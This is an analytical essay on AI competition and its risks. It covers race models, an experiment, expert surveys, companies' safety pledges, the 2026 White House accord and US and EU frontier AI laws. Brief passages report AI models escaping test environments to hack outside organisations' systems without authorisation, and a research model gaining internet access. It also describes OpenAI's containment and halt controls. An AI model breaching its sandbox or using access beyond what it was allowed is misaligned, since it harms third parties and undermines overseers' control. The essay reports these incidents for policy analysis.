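A company can also take risks by moving too fast. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why it might. One is that companies compete for commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is that they share a hazard, because a catastrophe at one company would destroy every company's future profits. Each company counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

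Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers, with the safety share fixed at 5%. The danger, which Gan interprets as misalignment, comes partly from having capable systems in use and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and in the baseline a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

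Slowing down therefore lets companies reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them for longer to the systems they already have. In the baseline, the first effect is larger, so delay makes the takeoff safer.

To see why racing companies still refuse to delay, suppose one of three companies waits a month, and the reduced danger is worth x to all three together, measured as a percentage of one company's future value. The company that waits gets only a third of this benefit. It loses 0.25% because its profits arrive later and 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. It will therefore wait only if x/3 is at least 2.75%, which means x must be at least 8.3%. If a common rule delayed all three companies, nobody's odds would change, and the month would be worth waiting for whenever x was at least 0.25%. Racing companies therefore require 33 times as much safety benefit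 to accept a month's delay as they would under a common rule.

The table shows how far this difference changes the outcome.

| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the same share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
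| The common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A share of 0.06% is close to a halt in capability research, so the rule in the third row is very demanding. The last row is probably a better guide to what governments might consider, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' joint profits and leaves out both the public's losses from a catastrophe and its gains from faster progress, so it is not an estimate of the best speed for society.

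The share of the added risk that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each company count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger.

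### Restraint by one company, and open publication

In Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If a single company cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring. Most of the remaining risk comes from those two rivals.

Rivals may not slow down at all, depending on how large the prize is compared with the value each company keeps if it loses. For small changes in speed, Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up. A promise by all three companies to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, leaves this incentive in place.

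More safety research reduces the risk, but companies cancel part of the benefit by going faster. When Gan has every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the racing companies put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1%.

A less obvious way to slow the race is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately, which would end the contest because no company could get ahead. Extra research would move all three companies forward equally, increasing the danger and bringing profits closer in the same proportion. Each company would therefore face the same trade-off between danger and delay as it would under a common rule, and would want the same slow pace.

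This holds only if companies publish all their research immediately. In practice, they publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish. The model also leaves out misuse, which would be easier if companies published every capability finding.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's inputs are judgements about a scenario, presented as an illustration. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that figure, so the model is not evidence that the contest is this strong. If the other inputs are right, it does show that impatience and the shared hazard alone could not explain such a fast race.

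If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%. The contest would then account for 69% of the gap if Gan removed it before the shared hazard, 20% if Gan removed it afterwards, and 44% on average. Because the shared hazard would be the larger cause on average, liability or insurance for catastrophic harm would matter more relative to measures that shrink the prize.

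The model cannot be fitted to takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest makes three companies settle on a 50% research share. But when Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, the companies race at the maximum possible share of 95%.

The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the shared hazard alone then push companies past the 50% share. Many AI researchers may put the risk that low. Gan cites surveys in which their median estimate is 5% to 10%, though Gan's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

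The value of safety research matters even more. If a 12-month pause would still leave a risk above about 49%, the model again does not fit. If companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. So anyone who doubts that a few extra years would produce useful safety knowledge has good reason to doubt Gan's case for delay.

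### The number of companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the chance of disaster rises.

When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching it is negative for them. Suppose that ten equally matched companies are racing for a prize worth 100, and that every company would lose 100 in a disaster, whether or not it raced. The chance of disaster is 60% if all ten race and 58% if one drops out. Each company expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56 if it races with the others and −58 if it alone drops out. Each therefore stays in, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

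This may help explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. In the University of Chicago's summary of the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support regulation because common limits relieve the competitive pressure on them. That would make their calls for rules more credible, but companies would be no more likely to restrain themselves before such rules exist.

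In Gan's model, too, the risk rises as more companies join the race. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan gives each new company its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among the companies. Their similar results under these different assumptions somewhat strengthen the case that adding competitors increases the risk.

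The models differ on what one careful company can do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to developing AI more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. The commitment must be credible because rivals have no reason to respond to a promise that the company could quietly break. They also find that restricting resources can backfire. In a market with few companies, giving each of them more resources makes the result safer because they spend part of the increase on safety, but in a crowded market it makes the result more dangerous.

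### When fear of disaster stops a race

So far, higher risk has not stopped anyone from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that it can when companies can watch each other and respond. In the paper's model, two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause up to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is no higher than safety knowledge allows. Once it is higher, a disaster may occur at any time and end both companies' profits. The companies can "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

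The outcome depends on the yearly risk of racing compared with what a company gains from going faster. Suppose that a year of progress at full speed raises a company's profits by 10%, that a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 5%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. There are then three cases:

- Below 2.5% a year, the companies race. If both speed up, each gains 5% from a full year's extra progress, or 2.5% for the half that pacing gives up, and this is more than the danger costs them.
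- Between 2.5% and 5% a year, both racing and pacing are stable. The companies may prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing.
- Above 5% a year, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not. The leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, because the danger costs it more than the profit it gives up.

The middle case seems the most important for policy. There, the companies race because of what each expects the other to do, so changing those expectations could end the race without changing anyone's profits. The threat of a renewed race is enough to keep both companies to the slower pace.

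Even in this model, high risk does not always stop companies from racing. If capability is already far ahead of safety, companies may lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they keep racing. High risk also deters companies only if they know how dangerous racing is, and real companies do not. A company that believes the risk is 1% a year will race even if the true figure is 10%.

Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead when the rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if rivals discover the cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the delay. The case for openness is stronger here than in the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, because here companies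 can use the information to punish cheating, while in the earlier model they only learn how close the race is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that fear of a catastrophe deters nobody from moving first. In its model, the harm from a catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when a company compares moving first with moving second. Fear gives the leader a reason to slow down if doing so reduces the danger, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, but it changes little if a rival would create the same danger anyway.

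### Whether safety can help a company win

Competition may also reward caution, because customers want AI systems that work reliably, and companies that sell dangerous products lose sales, face lawsuits and attract regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), note that the pharmaceutical industry also rewards speed but does not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

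The objection is to the assumption that safety lowers a team's score. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers performance by a full unit. Suppose safer products bring in revenue that pays for faster development, so that each unit of safety lowers performance by only k units. The score becomes c − ks, and the same derivation gives a maximum safety level of D/(ke). With a lead of D = 0.3, e = 1 and k = 0.5, the leader's maximum safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If k is 0.3 or less, the leader can choose total safety.

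Market rewards can therefore greatly reduce the pressure to cut safety work, but only strong rewards can remove it completely. Askell and colleagues note that competition reduces safety work even when that work speeds up development, as long as spending the money on something else would speed it up more.

They also question the assumption that arriving first is very valuable. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries this has outweighed the advantage of being first. A weaker first-mover advantage corresponds to a lower e in Armstrong and colleagues' model and to a contest less sensitive to arrival dates in Gan's, and either change makes the race safer.

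Askell and colleagues still doubt that existing rewards for safety are sufficient for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the companies may not know either. Many of the people a model could harm are not its customers. Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion caused $10 trillion of damage, even a perfect court could make it pay only 1% of the cost, so the company has too little reason to prevent the accident.

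*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly distinguishes ordinary accidents from catastrophic ones. Competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files is both unsafe and a bad product. Research on rare catastrophes is much less likely to pay for itself before a rival releases its next model, and the paper argues that companies neglect it. The objection therefore seems largely right about everyday reliability but much weaker for loss of control and mass harm.

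### A simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps, and Unsafe also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

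The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who finished first or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 68 if they avoided a setback, but where the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, they would have only a one in ten chance of avoiding it. Players often chose Unsafe, even in the group with that maximum risk.

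The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, and supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups.

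The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their rivals. In one of their analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen it in the previous round. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (P = 0.048 and P = 0.113). The pattern did not hold after a player's own Unsafe choice. These findings are exploratory, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

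The setback also fell only on the person who took the risk, not on rivals or the public, so the experiment did not test the shared hazard at the centre of Gan's model. It had no comparison group without a competitor, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking the race caused. The experiment provides some evidence that unsafe choices spread from one player to another, but little about how executives would act when millions of other people might suffer.

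### What experts expect

There is no direct evidence on catastrophic races, so expert judgement is one of the few guides available. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's reasons. Those with relevant expertise rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", meaning races between developers or states, at 3.49 out of 5. It tied for the highest rating among 24 risks with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

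On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less than human extinction. These estimates were personal judgements, and the experts may have disagreed about which harms to attribute to a race and which to the systems it produced.

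They rated the concentration of power almost as severe, at 3.47. Reducing the number of companies to make the race safer would make the remaining ones more powerful.

When the experts assumed that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that this may not mean races are especially easy to control, because the risks with the highest initial ratings also had the most room to fall.

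## What companies did with their safety pledges

If the race models are roughly right, we should expect companies to keep the safety promises that require little sacrifice and weaken those that might let a rival overtake them. Leading developers have been making such promises since 2023, and their record so far mostly fits this prediction, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back at times when no law required it.

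### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), so the accord covers today's models as well as superhuman ones.

The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up if they train or deploy frontier models:

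- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
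- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. But the accord imposes no legal duties or penalties and doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI. Its signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, 2026). Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). A company could therefore meet its pledge while asking its auditor only narrow questions.

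Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, so signing probably required little change. The race models would predict this kind of promise from companies, and in Gan's model, audits alone do not remove the incentive to hurry.

The accord might still do some good. Executives would find internal safety warnings harder to ignore if a board committee also heard them. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's wording on hacking also responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had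 disclosed a testing incident of its own.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of turning its measures into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. In October the White House and some leading companies added another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

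### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight pledges at the White House. The pledges included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and developing ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

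These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company has good reasons not to publish details of its security, so a zero may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. The race models would predict some neglect, since strong security slows researchers down and customers rarely see it, but the study cannot separate the two explanations, and neither can outsiders relying on a voluntary commitment.

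The next set of promises went further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold for intolerable risk, though each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. Its 65 criteria were drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

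Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not doing what a competitor had already agreed to do, although standards from older industries may be too demanding for a field that is still working out how to measure its risks.

Grading a company's safety framework cannot show whether the company would stop when the framework required it to, but there is some evidence on smaller promises. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation only weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its public promises. Nobody had the authority to settle the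 dispute because the commitments did not appoint anyone to judge compliance.

### How safety frameworks changed under competition

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

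OpenAI reasons that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives weapons advice to anyone who asks, blocking that advice in a second model prevents little extra harm. The argument is sound for a single company considering misuse, but it becomes a problem when every company reasons this way, because one careless release then gives all the others a reason to relax their own safeguards. The argument is also weaker for misalignment, because a second system that escapes control adds to the danger of the first.

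Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said before OpenAI did that their safeguards could depend on competitors. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold and so posed a serious risk to the world. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

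Commercial pressure seems to have affected testing as well. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, which may be partly true, since automation speeds up many tests.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to meet the corresponding safety standards. Except in extreme emergencies, this promise did not depend on what rivals did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise. The new policy separates Anthropic's unconditional commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and puts many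 of the most demanding safeguards among the recommendations.

Anthropic said it made the change because testing methods had left it unsure whether some models had crossed its thresholds, governments had been slow to act, and it could not meet some of the highest security standards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping alone.

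Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that outsiders could judge it against. It still expects to delay development, but only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That condition makes some sense in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But it also allows a company in second place to continue, and the lead among frontier developers can change within weeks.

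Amodei defends the wider strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this. But he now thinks that developers need to slow down. He proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace at the frontier.

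Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks offers some support for his argument. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the practices that spread most easily may be those that burden companies least, and clauses that excuse a company when its rivals misbehave have spread too.

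### When companies held back

The race models suggest that voluntary restraint, where it occurs, should be short, require little sacrifice or be confined to companies that feel secure. In an early case, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but released it in stages because it feared misuse. Two graduate students published their own version in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI released the full model in November. The delay did OpenAI little harm and gave researchers some months to look for misuse, but it did not stop others from copying the work.

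*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available models had narrowed. Its restraint may have delayed the commercial race by a few months, but OpenAI started it anyway. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. That seems fair in this case, though nobody can know how well an earlier Claude would have sold.

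Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model from public use in spring 2026 over safety concerns, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports. Mythos was one of a new class of models that find security flaws with unusual speed and precision. Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest product, but defenders gained time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The decision also led a White House hostile to AI regulation to consider reviewing new models. Other developers continued their work, and by July open-weight models were approaching the leading closed ones in hacking ability.

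In June the administration used export controls, an existing legal power, to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress calls this step unprecedented. No voluntary commitment could have compelled a company to withdraw its models.

OpenAI's pauses came closest to the restraint safety researchers had asked for, because they affected training as well as release. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026), on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

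*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI then adopted. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and reviewers must approve each step from research to internal use to public release. These measures go well beyond the accord's general wording, but OpenAI wrote them and can change them.

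The second pause lasted 11 days. In Gan's baseline, a month's delay costs a racing company 2.75% of its future value, so 11 days would cost about 1%, or roughly $14 billion for a company worth $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at that valuation during the pause, so investors do not seem to have been very alarmed. The company also kept selling its products and presented a large set of new ones on September 29, before it had resumed training its most capable models.

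Rivals showed little sign of slowing. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace earlier in September. But Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic released a record-setting model on November 9. Companies may have trained those models before the pause, so the releases are better evidence of whether launches slowed than of whether research did. OpenAI does not appear to have lost much ground either, since the research group Epoch AI found in November that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with Anthropic's.

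These cases show that companies will accept a short delay, especially after a frightening incident in their own laboratories. None of these companies held back for long after a rival had caught up.

### How federal rules became voluntary

A law could remove companies' fear of falling behind competitors by applying the same limit to every company it covers. The United States came fairly close to requiring testing in May 2026. A draft executive order would have required 90 days of testing before a frontier model's release, but the order that Trump signed on June 2 asks companies to voluntarily submit models 30 days before release, according to The Next Web. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune (2026)).

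The administration finished the details of the voluntary process in August but did not publish them. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release them, since the public could not otherwise tell what companies had agreed to. Keeping guidelines secret weakens them, because journalists and researchers cannot criticise a company for ignoring them.

Officials gave different reasons for leaving safety to the companies. Sacks told an interviewer that fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that government should not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026)). Bessent's worry is reasonable, because a company whose model has passed an official test may try to blame the government when something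 goes wrong. But a law can require testing and still leave the company liable, as laws on medicines often do.

Congress did not establish binding rules either. On the day of the accord, a single senator's objection blocked a bill that would have created them. The Senate can pass a bill quickly, without a recorded vote, only if every member consents. After an objection, the bill can still pass, but it needs time on the floor and usually 60 of the 100 votes to end debate.

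### Lobbying and the push to override state laws

With Congress deadlocked, states have written most of the American law on frontier AI, and the industry has focused much of its effort there. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Breaches that caused serious harm would have carried penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of their uses.

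A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The vetoed bill would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first offence involving a model that cost $1 billion to train. New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry opposition, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

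Technology investors have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the accord for his company. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

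The effect of this money is hard to judge. Both governors had their own reasons for wanting weaker bills, including fear of driving away employers. The industry has also lost important votes. Several large technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The House of Representatives approved the ban in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025 Trump then issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and telling officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. The White House (2026) later published a National Policy Framework for AI, but Congress had not enacted it by the summer. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress acts. The threat of an expensive lawsuit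 may still discourage other states from legislating.

### What the law now requires

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further and carries much larger fines. The table compares the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models with the laws of California and New York.

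| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models presumed to pose systemic risk because their training took more than 10^25 calculations | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations | Much the same companies as in California |
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
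| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Timing | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

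For a developer that earns $20 billion a year, the European maximum fine is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue, while a $1 million fine is about 26 minutes. If outsiders would notice a breach one time in ten, the expected fine falls from $1 million to $100,000, which would deter almost no commercially important breach. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which would be a greater threat than the fine for many developers.

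The American laws may still work better than these figures suggest. A public case by a state attorney general could damage a company's reputation with customers and investors, and whistleblower protection makes breaches easier to detect. California law now also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

California law prohibits a developer from breaking its published safety framework, but allows it to change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's 2026 revision or OpenAI's clause about rivals would therefore be lawful if the company explained it. The law's effect will depend largely on how officials apply it. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

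None of the three sets of rules limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires government approval before a model is released. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy paper from December, calls on governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft did not sign the September accord. Its support is evidence that a large AI company can favour a binding rule, but Microsoft also makes money by selling other developers' models, so it has less to lose from one.

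### Public opinion and the case against a patchwork

Most Americans seem to want more caution than the law provides. The polling centre AP-NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

Such polls have limited influence on legislators. Someone can say that AI is moving too fast and still vote on prices or immigration, and respondents are not asked which law they would support or what they would give up for it. But the companies and investors affected by a bill follow every amendment and can pay people to argue about it. Opposition to rapid AI development is becoming better organised, however. Protesters marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026, and by October a campaign called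 Team Human was demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

The industry's main argument against state laws is that fifty different sets of rules would be costly and confusing. A developer releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest state could in effect set the rules for every state. Definitions and deadlines also differ. The same incident may have to be reported within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and filling in several forms takes staff away from fixing the problem. Small companies may be unable to afford the lawyers that large ones can, which could protect the biggest developers from competition. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that critics also warn regulation could stifle innovation.

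This is partly convincing, because a single national standard would be simpler and a federal agency could probably hire more technical experts than three separate states. The argument about small companies is weaker for the current laws, whose main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. New York also rewrote its law to resemble California's, so the state laws vary less than the word "patchwork" suggests.

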